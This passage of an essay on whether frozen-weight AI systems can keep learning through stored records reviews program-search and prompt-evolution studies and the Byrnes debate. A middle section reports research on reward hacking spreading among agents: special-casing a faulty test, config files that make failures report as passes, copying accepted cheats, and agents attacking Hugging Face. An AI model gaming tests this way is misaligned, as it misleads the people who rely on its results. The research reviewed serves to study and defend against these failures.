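| 8B, Hadamard matrix | Higher | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |

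With equal steps, the trained version had the better average every time. Wang and colleagues write that it also wins with fewer steps, but their averages include an exception on the Hadamard problem, which asks for a table of +1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant. There, the small frozen model overtook the trained one when given three times as many steps, so freezing the weights slowed the search without lowering the level it could reach.

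Other runs look stalled. On the third autocorrelation inequality, two of the three frozen 8B runs made no progress in their last 35 steps, which produced about 18,000 programs. In circle packing, tripling the number of steps closed less than a quarter of the small model's gap. The larger model had almost no gap to close, because both versions had nearly reached the best known packing.

A search can also stall because its record is too limited, so a stall does not prove that frozen weights are the cause. When Wang and colleagues ran the small model with frozen weights and a database of only 70 programs, it improved quickly and then gained little. With a database of 10,000, it improved more slowly at first but reached better results in long runs. They also trained the small model with a simpler database that ranked programs by score alone, without niches or islands. Its average in circle packing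 fell from 2.3498 to 2.0486, about the same as the frozen model's average with the full database, so on this problem losing variety in the record lowered the average about as much as freezing the weights.

### When training narrows the search

Training can also reduce variety. If the software keeps reinforcing the approach that scores best now, the model may stop proposing an approach that would have done better after more work. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *CURIO* by adding a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover. When the model picks a word other than its most likely choice, a small second network predicts how the model's internal state will change. Larger prediction errors earn a larger bonus, and the bonus shrinks as training goes on.

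The bonus improved the three-run average on five of six mathematical problems and matched the best known result on the sixth. The programs also differed more from one another. The evidence that ordinary training narrows the search is mixed. In circle packing, the measure of variety under ordinary training fell from 294 to 158 and then recovered to 250, while on Erdős's problem it ended higher than it began. Feng and colleagues caution that programs with different code may still use the same ideas.

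### Using the trained model on other problems

AlphaEvolve usually starts each problem with a new database, so trained weights could carry over something that the database does not. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the small model from its best circle-packing run, froze it again and gave it two problems it had not trained on. On average, it did considerably better than the original model, and often as well as models trained on those problems, but its best results improved only slightly.

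This is transfer to different problems, though all of them involve editing Python programs to improve a mathematical score. To test whether the model had only learned to write valid edits, the team trained another copy on the third autocorrelation inequality and rewarded it only for formatting its edits correctly. That copy averaged 1.6783, no better than the frozen model, so format alone does not explain the gain from training on that problem. The team did not run the same check on the model it transferred between problems.

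Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not look for this kind of transfer, because they aimed to solve one problem and needed the trained weights only for that. Their fast program did carry over to other processors. On one that the search had never used for timing, it took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. A frozen system can also produce programs that transfer, as AlphaEvolve did with its scheduling rule.

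### SOAR and the relabelling of mistakes

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) tests transfer on many more problems. These come from ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule that the solver must apply to a new grid. The paper's system, SOAR, alternates between searching for programs that carry out the rule and training the model on what the search produced.

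For each puzzle, a language model writes 3,000 programs. The software then chooses promising ones and prompts the model another 3,000 times to correct them, showing it where their output was wrong. The programs vote on the answer, and those that fit more of the examples get more weight.

Most programs fail, but SOAR can still train on them. Suppose a puzzle requires turning a grid upside down, and a program mirrors it from left to right instead. The software replaces the puzzle's correct outputs with the ones the program produced. The program now correctly solves a different puzzle, about left-right mirroring, and the software adds the new puzzle and the program to the training data. For each puzzle, it selects 25 of the best programs and 25 of the worst to keep the data varied. It also trains the model on corrections that worked.

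After four rounds on 400 training puzzles, the team tested the models on 400 others. The table gives the percentage solved. The third column is for models trained only on their own attempts, and the fourth is for models trained on attempts pooled from all five. The last column adds two rounds of training on the test puzzles, without their answers.

| Model | Frozen | Own attempts | Pooled attempts | Pooled, plus test puzzles |
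|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

Pourcel and colleagues compare the first and last columns, both with 6,000 attempts per puzzle, and on that comparison training more than doubled the smallest model's score. But the model's own attempts accounted for only about 6 of the 22 points gained, and pooling added another 13. The pool included the work of much larger models, so part of the gain came from passing on abilities those models already had. The middle columns do show that training helped on puzzles the models had never seen.

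The equal budget counts only the final search, not the attempts that produced the training data. In a separate check, the team gave the frozen 7B model 12,600 attempts to match the compute used in one round of training, and the trained model still did much better. But that check used the training puzzles, and the trained model had learned from successful solutions to them. The team also reports that the frozen model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts, but the search ended at 6,000, which leaves only about 800 attempts in which to see a plateau.

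SOAR's frozen version also kept a weak record. It stored its attempts at the current puzzle but had only one worked example from other puzzles, while the trained version could draw on hundreds of puzzles through its weights. A fairer comparison would use a frozen system that carries over a library of tested functions, as EvoLib does, but the experiment did not include one.

### Evolving the prompt while training the weights

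Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, gave the frozen model a record that carries over between problems. The record is a population of system prompts, which are standing instructions the model reads before each problem. The method resembles GEPA's prompt evolution but can also train the weights on the same attempts.

In each round, the model attempts ten problems under three prompts, five times per prompt. Reinforcement learning updates the weights from the results. The software also ranks the three prompts and updates a long-term rating for each, similar to a chess rating. A frozen copy of the original model then compares successful and failed attempts under the winning prompt and edits that prompt. Later rounds favour prompts with high ratings or few comparisons so far.

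The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The first three tests cover competition mathematics and were run on DeepSeek-V3.1. The last consists of questions that require searching Wikipedia and was run on gpt-oss-120b. None of the test problems appeared in training, and those in BeyondAIME are at least as hard as the training problems.

| Version | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | AIME 2025 | Search questions |
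|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.3 | 36.5 | 48.6 | – |
| Only the prompts evolve | 48.6 | 40.0 | 57.3 | 34.0 |
| Only the weights change | 50.0 | 38.8 | 56.3 | 44.2 |
| Both | 52.7 | 45.1 | 60.6 | 48.6 |

In mathematics, the frozen model with evolving prompts did about as well as the trained model with a fixed prompt. Their scores differed by 1 to 1.5 points, and most results come from single runs, so these differences do not show that either method is better. On the search questions, the trained model scored 10 points higher, but that test had only 64 questions.

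Combining the prompts with training gave the best score every time. Zhang and colleagues call the two methods "deeply synergistic", but the combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains only on BeyondAIME, where the prompts alone added 3.5 points, training alone added 2.3, and both together added 8.6. On AIME 2025, the separate gains were 8.7 and 7.7 and the combined gain was 12.0, so the benefits of the two methods partly overlapped. The same was true on HMMT. The BeyondAIME result is fairly solid, since three runs averaged 44.8 with little variation. Extra attempts do not explain it, because tripling the attempts in ordinary training raised the score only from 38.8 to 39.2.

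The frozen version improved quickly and then levelled off, while the combined version kept improving. But the frozen version's record could hold only general advice, ideally in rules of no more than 32 words, and not programs or worked solutions. The plateau therefore applies to this kind of record, not to every system with frozen weights.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that prompts hold knowledge that people can put into words, such as which theorem suits a type of problem, while weights hold skills that come from practice. They describe this as an intuition they did not measure directly. It would explain why advice helped so much in mathematics, and it gives some support to Patel's saxophone analogy, because training on the search questions achieved something that written instructions did not. Even after training, the combined model needs its evolved prompt to perform at its best.

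## Cheating that spreads among agents with fixed weights

A record also preserves bad methods. In reward hacking, a system earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one agent raised its score without solving the intended problem. If several agents share a record, the others can pick up such a cheat from it, even though their weights stay fixed.

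In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models to test how easily this happens. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, where an agent is one model session in one round. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

### One wrong answer in the tests

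Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the faulty test. A cheating agent might write a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input and correct answers for all others.

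In teams, each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record without it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in later rounds, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

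The gap between 94% and 4% probably exaggerates the effect of the record. Some problems may be easier to cheat on than others, and on those an agent and its teammate would both be more likely to cheat, even if the record had no effect. Vaid avoided this difficulty in an experiment by planting the records. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
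|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of the rise may come from agents seeing honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although none of them had seen a cheat.

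### Copying or selection by reward

If agents imitate the methods they see regardless of score, a bad method can spread as easily as a good one, and the system's behaviour changes without improving.

In several of Vaid's results, agents seem to imitate earlier cheats. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. In the networks, cheating spread even though no submission had a label. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. This result is weak evidence of spread, because about as many agents had cheated in the first teams with an empty record.

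Acceptance of a cheat may have mattered about as much as exposure to it. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time when it saw no cheat. Seeing a cheat whose acceptance was reversed added roughly 24 points, and seeing one whose acceptance stood added another 28. These figures come from different experiments, so the split between the two effects is approximate.

The score could also affect agents without any label, because every agent could run the visible tests itself. An agent could see its correct program fail and then see a program with a special case pass. Agents that adopt a method because it passes are selecting by reward, even if the record doesn't show which submissions were accepted. Vaid likewise suggests that a teammate's cheat may show other agents a method that works, as well as signal that cheating is allowed. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code,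 so the idea spread rather than the code. To separate imitation from selection, researchers could plant a submission that breaks the rule and still fails the faulty test. If agents copied it as often as a working cheat, the score would not explain the copying.

An agent that picks up a teammate's method has learned something in the everyday sense, whatever the reason. To call the team a learning algorithm like natural selection, we would also need evidence that scores determine which methods survive. Vaid's software kept every submission from the previous round, accepted or rejected, so selection could act only through the agents' own choices.

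### Chains that pass on only what scored well

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used software that did select. They first trained small open models by reinforcement learning until the models cheated. One model most often cheated by adding a configuration file that made the testing software report failures as passes. Another ended the test program before it could record a failure. The team then built chains in which each agent received several of the previous agent's programs, all of which had passed the tests. Only the first agent had been through the training that produced the cheating.

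Let x be the share of cheats among the passing programs, and k the number of programs each agent sees. Let θ₁ be the chance that an agent produces a working cheat when exactly one of its examples is a cheat, and u₀ the chance that it passes when none is. If x is small, about kx of the agents see a cheat, so about kxθ₁ of all attempts are new cheats, compared with about u₀ honest passes. The share at the next step is therefore

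x′ ≈ Rx, where R = kθ₁/u₀.

Suppose k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1. If agents pass honestly 80% of the time, R is 0.625 and the cheat dies out. If they pass honestly only 25% of the time, R is 2 and the cheat's share doubles at each step while it is still rare. R works like the relative fitness of a rare type in the replicator equation, so cheating in these chains spreads by selection as well as by copying.

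On the full set of problems, honest programs usually reduced the share of cheats. On problems that a model failed at least half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and it increased with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those chains, comments that justified the cheat became more common and more persuasive over time.

Code from the sixth step also spread better than the original code. In one test, agents saw five examples and could revise their programs after failing. Qwen3-235B agents that failed at first went on to cheat 83% of the time with sixth-step examples and 16% with the originals. A small Gemma model wrote the originals and the much stronger Gemini wrote the later code, so the difference may reflect the stronger model rather than accumulation over the steps. Comparing Gemini's sixth step with its first would show how much the chain contributed.

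Ratings can have a similar effect within one agent's memory. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave models invented histories of actions and feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had scored well but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the histories. Telling models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. In a longer simulation, a service agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and soon began giving refunds too freely.

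### How much carries over

Vaid's teams clearly pass the test for dependence on the record, since one planted entry raised Luna's cheating from 44% to 96%. They also retain the cheat from round to round, but only on the same problem. The evidence for accumulation is weak, because more agents cheated over time but the cheat did not get better. It was only a special case for one input, so there was little to improve.

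Cheating carried over from one problem to another mostly within a single conversation. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70% of the time on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that chance could explain. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, although those networks also had no acceptance labels. Because the cheating carried over mainly through text still in the model's context, it was closer to in-context learning than to a lasting skill.

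### What a test of the model alone can miss

With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone and in nearly every case once its record contained an accepted cheat. The 7% rate was accurate for the model working alone, but it greatly understated how often the team would cheat.

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents may not have the same safety properties as its members, and notes that developers' reports on new models contain very few tests of groups. In one example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. Anderson cautions that these agents probably found the message board they shared only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have amplified a tendency that each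 agent already had.

Testers can find some of these tendencies without running a team. In many of Vaid's experiments, a single live agent read a record that Vaid had prepared, and the sentence about acceptance was enough to reveal the problem. Predicting which records a model will encounter is harder. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 copied a cheat on its first attempt less than 1% of the time. A test of first attempts would have missed the cheating that occurred when the first attempt failed and the model could try again, which happened in up to about 30% of those cases, depending on whose code it had seen.

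Some spread is easy to prevent with a warning. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) evolved messages designed to make agents adopt an idea and pass it on. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Warnings also helped in Vaid's teams. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and 2 after two. But a warning helped much less once the software had accepted the cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated. A test that wrongly accepts bad work therefore makes later warnings less effective.

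### Whether a record is easier to correct than weights

One reason to prefer records, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is that someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. People can also read a record directly, and Vaid could change one line and measure the effect.

However, deleting a cheat does not stop the model from producing it again. Even with an empty record, Luna often cheated when it had information that passing code would be accepted. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another. Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat would stop it from spreading.

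A deleted entry may also survive in summaries and programs that the system made from it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, let the software summarize the agent's memory, and then deleted the original message. A single question still recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases. This is easy to detect because the summary repeated the message word for word. In a subtler case from *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed a preference from an agent's source text. The agent never mentioned the preference again but still acted on it in 80% of episodes.

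Both problems can be solved if the software logs which entries came from which. Saleh and colleagues never recovered a deleted message after removing every summary that drew on it and rebuilding those summaries from the remaining messages. Yao and colleagues restore a state saved before the unwanted item arrived and replay everything since then without it. If the item arrived at step τ of a T-step session, this takes T − τ + 1 steps, so removing an item from step 90 of 100 means replaying 11. They prove that this produces exactly the state the agent would have reached without the item, provided that the replay is deterministic and the agent has not already acted on the outside world, for instance by sending an email. No method for removing one lesson from a trained model's weights is as exact and takes as little computation.

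Existing memory systems rarely keep such logs. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them and found that 69.8% to 94.3% of affected entries stayed available after someone deleted, corrected or replaced their source. With complete logs, the figure fell to zero, but much useful material also became unavailable. On one benchmark, trying every possible repair after a deletion restored only 24.6% of the entries the software tried to rebuild, and on another it restored 5.5%.

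A larger library is harder to inspect. Suppose a library has 100,000 entries, of which 10 are harmful, and an automatic check finds all 10 but also flags 1% of the good ones. Someone then has to read about 1,010 entries to find the 10. The check is also only as good as its criteria for harmful entries.

Stored lessons can make an agent less safe even when no single entry is harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents with fixed weights stored lessons only from harmless tasks. On a web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When instructions of the same length replaced the lessons, the share was 38%, so the content of the lessons caused the rise. Most of the lessons described how to get a task done, which made the agent more likely to act when it should have refused. Retrieving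 more lessons at once made the agent even less safe. Adding examples of refusals made it safer, but it then failed more often on harmless tasks.

A reviewer could approve every entry in such a memory and still end up with a less safe agent. Deleting the whole memory would restore the original behaviour, but the agent would also lose the skill it had gained. Developers can also undo retraining by restoring an earlier copy of the model's weights, so the record loses much of its advantage over retraining when the harm is spread over many entries.

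## The objection that stored results are not real learning

If deleting an agent's memory removes a skill, the skill must depend on that memory. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher with the strict definition of learning, would reply that the memory holds only information and that the understanding is in the model's weights. In his view, an LLM can use a concept fluently only if the concept appeared many times in its training. If he is right, a system built around a frozen model can improve its programs and notes for a while but will run out of ideas the model can use.

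### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes made his case in a 2026 post. It has four steps.

1. Real continual learning produces knowledge as well as information. Information keeps track of what is going on, while knowledge includes new ways of thinking about the world. Byrnes argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.
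2. Its capacity is open-ended. His examples are the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari games in 2013, and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Both started from random weights and became experts, and what they learned later built on what they had learned before.
3. It can discover things that nobody has demonstrated. The Atari network improves without an expert to copy, and humanity invented language, mathematics and science without a teacher.
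4. A network with fixed weights cannot reproduce this process. Suppose a network like an LLM watches a deep Q network improve over a million steps and learns to predict its moves. Someone then freezes the imitator and lets it play on. The original would keep improving, because each step changes its weights. The imitator would have to work out the effect of millions of such changes using only the temporary values it computes as it reads its input. Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a few updates this way, but he thinks the only practical way to get the result of millions is to carry them out.

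The fourth step would not apply to an ideal imitator that searched through every possible program, because it would eventually find the deep Q network's own learning rule and run it. But a real network can only compute functions that its design allows.

Byrnes then imagines sealing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Dario Amodei's phrase for future AI) for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks human geniuses would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but LLMs with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows were. His reason is that he does not believe an LLM could understand, criticise or build on an entirely unfamiliar science from a giant textbook in its context.

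Byrnes has also described a version that researchers could test. They would train a model on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask questions that go beyond the books. He predicts that the model would fail, because nearly every sentence in these books connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A reader needs to understand matrices to understand matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication to understand eigenvectors. An LLM runs its whole network once for each token it writes, and the network has a fixed number of layers, so it would have to work through this chain of concepts again for every token.

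Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that LLMs are dumb or cannot scale to superintelligence. He also accepts that software that repeatedly collected data and updated a model's weights would be a genuine continual learner, but he doubts that a closed group of LLMs could invent useful new concepts that way.

### Whether better notes would help

One commenter objected that writing removes the limit set by a model's number of layers. A model could work out what a matrix is and write a clear explanation. When it read the explanation back, its early layers could represent the idea, leaving the later layers available to build on it.

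Byrnes replied that the model's notes are only more textbook material. The books in the context already explain matrices, but the model failed to understand them, and it reads its own notes with the same weights. He doubts that a model that had never seen linear algebra could understand eigenvectors from any text in a single pass through the network.

The commenter answered that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, and to try another when one did not work. The commenter also pointed out that automating AI research may not require as many layers of new concepts as linear algebra, because the field's existing concepts still leave plenty of useful work to do. Byrnes's argument does not rule this out. It would limit what a frozen system could eventually discover, but the system might transform the economy well before reaching that limit.

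### A database that keeps growing

Another commenter asked why a growing database should not count as learning. If an LLM agent stores a user's favourite colour and looks it up years later, the agent has acquired a fact. Over time the database might hold the practical knowledge of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about Grog, a man from 30,000 BC. Someone gives Grog a database of modern knowledge and asks him to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Grog finds a rule about the safe energy of a pulsed laser, but he does not know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before he could use the rule. Byrnes added that a modern engineer who woke up in 2100 would be just as helpless with that century's database.

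Grog's difficulty is partly that strangers wrote his notes, using concepts that took thousands of years to develop. In most generate-and-select systems, the model that reads a note has the same weights as the model that wrote it, so the note will usually rely on concepts the reader already has. Each entry need only go one step beyond what the model can already do. Byrnes would say this stops working once an entry depends on many earlier entries that are also unfamiliar. Grog's case doesn't show when that happens, because he has to take all the steps at once.

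### Programs that nobody has to understand

A record can also hold programs that a computer runs. Grog could use a finished lidar without understanding lasers, and AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that Google's data centres run without a language model. A frozen model that had never seen linear algebra could call a stored function to find eigenvectors, if the record included a note in familiar terms on when the function was useful.

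Byrnes anticipated part of this reply. He grants that an LLM could in principle carry out any computation by following instructions it did not understand, but he considers this unrealistic and irrelevant. Using a program is also easier than extending it, and someone who can only operate a lidar cannot design the next version.

Extending a program does not always require understanding it either. Like natural selection, a frozen generator could improve a stored program by trial and error without understanding anything about it, if the selector rewarded partial progress and tests were fast enough.

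Byrnes has a better case on the number of tests. He notes that searching over learning algorithms takes so much computation that researchers mostly use it to adjust a few settings. Even the ambitious searches he knows of cover only about 100 bits, or 100 yes-or-no choices, far less than the information in a learning algorithm's source code. In an older post, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes explained that automated search works best for algorithms that are quick to run but too complicated for people to design, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rest on a few simple principles.

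Suppose one test of a learning algorithm takes a week and a company can run 1,000 tests at a time. It can complete 52,000 a year, enough to try every combination of 15 yes-or-no choices, but 100 choices have about 10³⁰ combinations. If the selector could score each choice separately, though, 100 tests would be enough, and a language model that knew the research literature would skip most of the bad options. The number of tests needed is therefore a strong objection to blind search, but a weaker one to systems with a well-informed generator.

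If a frozen agent wrote a program that kept training another model, the system would even contain a continual learner by Byrnes's own definition.

### Fixed brains and growing culture

Pope's account of culture does not refute Byrnes. People went from stone tools to spacecraft while newborn brains barely changed, but people's brains change as they read, and a frozen model's weights do not. Byrnes imagines a student who spends months learning linear algebra and then sends her notes back in time to her earlier self. The earlier self would still need weeks of study, because the notes are just another textbook. *Against evolution* compares the human genome to the code that trains an AI agent, learning during life to the training, and an adult's thinking to the trained agent. Of the three human elements, only the genome stayed nearly the same through history.

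A closer human parallel is anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the memory features of AI systems to the diaries and whiteboards these patients use. A footnote adds that the patients still get better at motor skills with practice, without remembering the practice. A frozen model cannot improve even in that way, which supports Patel's point about the saxophone. However, a frozen model starts out with most of the world's published science in memory, which no patient does.

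### Editing memory or editing weights

Byrnes had a similar debate in the comments on *Against evolution*, mainly with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. GPT-3 was still a leading model at the time. Byrnes argued that nobody can learn linear algebra without changing their synapses, the connections between brain cells. Shah agreed that this was true of people but saw no reason why an AI could not learn the subject by editing an external memory.

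Byrnes answered that expertise has a structure that information in working memory or on paper lacks, so such information gets in the way more as it accumulates. Someone who learns to repair bicycles picks up thousands of connected facts, such as how a loose chain looks and how it feels to the rider. He describes expertise as many small routines that stay inactive until the right situation appears. For example, a programmer may believe that Python code runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac. This rough rule is safe because other routines become active when there is an exception, such as file paths.

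Stored text often does behave like this, and models that keep rewriting their own notes can do worse than they did without any. But Byrnes's Python example suggests a remedy. A record can contain a program that scans every new file and warns when it finds a file path, and it also stays silent until needed. This works when someone can write the trigger in code. It is harder to write a program that detects when a paragraph has become dull, which is closer to what Patel wants from an editor.

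Another participant found it odd that an AI might keep its English in its weights and its French in a memory. If it read a correction to an old fact, the correction would go into the memory while the mistake stayed in the weights. Shah thought this was plausible, and expected developers to train knowledge from the memory into the weights from time to time, with days or more of use between rounds.

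Shah suggested that he and Byrnes really disagreed about whether a general AI could be reasonably efficient without changing its own weights after training. He could believe that changing them was the most efficient method, but he would have been surprised if it was many orders of magnitude more efficient. Byrnes preferred the word "effective" to "efficient", because he thought an AI that couldn't change its weights would be limited in what it could do, however many resources it used.

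*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment that favours learning in weights. Models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their context. An ordinary model lost much of the first language when it learned the second. Adding layers whose weights changed during use restored most of what it had lost. A system with a record might avoid this problem by loading only the notes for the language it needed, but the experiment did not include such a system.

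### Searle's room and Otto's notebook

Part of this dispute is about words. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. By that definition, a frozen model with a growing record could qualify. When the commenter with the database pressed him, Byrnes said he had no opinion on whether to call such a system a continual learner and cared only whether it could do what he had described.

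Philosophers have had a similar argument about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and by following rules about the shapes of the symbols, he produces answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, because the man follows one without understanding Chinese.

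The systems reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. A defender of frozen AI systems can likewise say that the model is only one part of a system, and that the whole system learns.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not understand any Chinese. His critics reply that the man might be running a second system whose understanding he does not share, much as a computer can run a program that has abilities the operating system lacks.

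The debate over Searle's Chinese room can't settle Byrnes's question, because Searle grants that the room answers perfectly and denies only that it understands, while Byrnes predicts that the frozen system will give bad answers. In Searle's story, memorising the rules makes no difference to whether the man understands. For an LLM, memorising the record would mean moving it into the weights, which is the change Byrnes thinks matters.

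Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a more favourable comparison in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains.

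Short notes that the software loads into every session meet these conditions fairly well, but a huge archive that the model often fails to search does not. Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, though, it gives him only an address. He already knows what museums and streets are, so in Byrnes's terms the notebook supplies information. Someone could accept Clark and Chalmers's whole argument and still doubt that a notebook could teach Otto linear algebra.

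### Concepts that were not in the training data

Even people who agree on what "learning" means can disagree about how far a frozen generator can build on concepts that were absent from its training. A simple calculation shows why the answer may depend on how many of these concepts a new step requires. Suppose the generator uses each unfamiliar concept correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A step that requires n of them then succeeds with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the system needs on average about 3 tries with 10 concepts, 190 with 50, and 38,000 with 100. If training raised the reliability to 99%, the step with 100 concepts would need only about 3 tries. Stored programs could also help, because one tested function can replace many concepts.

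In this model, the disagreement between Shah and Byrnes depends on how reliably a frozen model uses a new concept and how many new concepts it has to use together. Both numbers are hard to measure, because any success might come from recombining old concepts. When a commenter mentioned that LLMs can complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours, Byrnes answered that this involved no learning, because the models have read so much code that they only need to recombine what they already know. He may be right, but testing his claim requires material known to be new to the model.

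In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report a test close to his linear algebra experiment. They trained models on text from before 1931 and gave them problems in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, with a few unrelated Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 tries at every problem. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the examples included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

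This is roughly what Byrnes would expect, but the largest of these models had only 13 billion parameters, and the results improved slowly as the models grew. The models also had no Python textbook and no way to save functions that worked. A better test would provide both and measure whether the system solved harder problems as its library of saved functions grew.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing new material, such as the laws of an imaginary country or the manual for an invented product, and set 1,899 tasks that depended on it. Ten leading models of the time solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% on tasks such as working out a law from experimental data. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so the models were using the new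 material, though not reliably.

CL-bench is less like Byrnes's unknown science than it first appears, because an imaginary country's laws still involve familiar ideas such as courts and precedents. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or context, and 71.6% to an explicit statement. Many failures may therefore come from overlooking an instruction. The paper also found that twelve existing methods did little better than giving the model the full context.

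*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that tests separately whether models have a concept and whether they can use it. The researchers assigned unrelated words to positions on a grid, which the models were not shown. The models instead read a long sequence of words in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before, and their internal values came to reflect the grid's layout. They then saw examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and had to apply it to another word. On a four-by-four grid, the best accuracy among open models was about 40%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

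When Lepori and colleagues wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt, some open models scored above 75% and the Gemini models were almost perfect. The models could use the structure once it was written down, without any change to their weights. This is evidence that records can help, because a system that worked out the coordinates in one step could store them for the next. It also fits Byrnes's view, since every model already has the concept of a grid.

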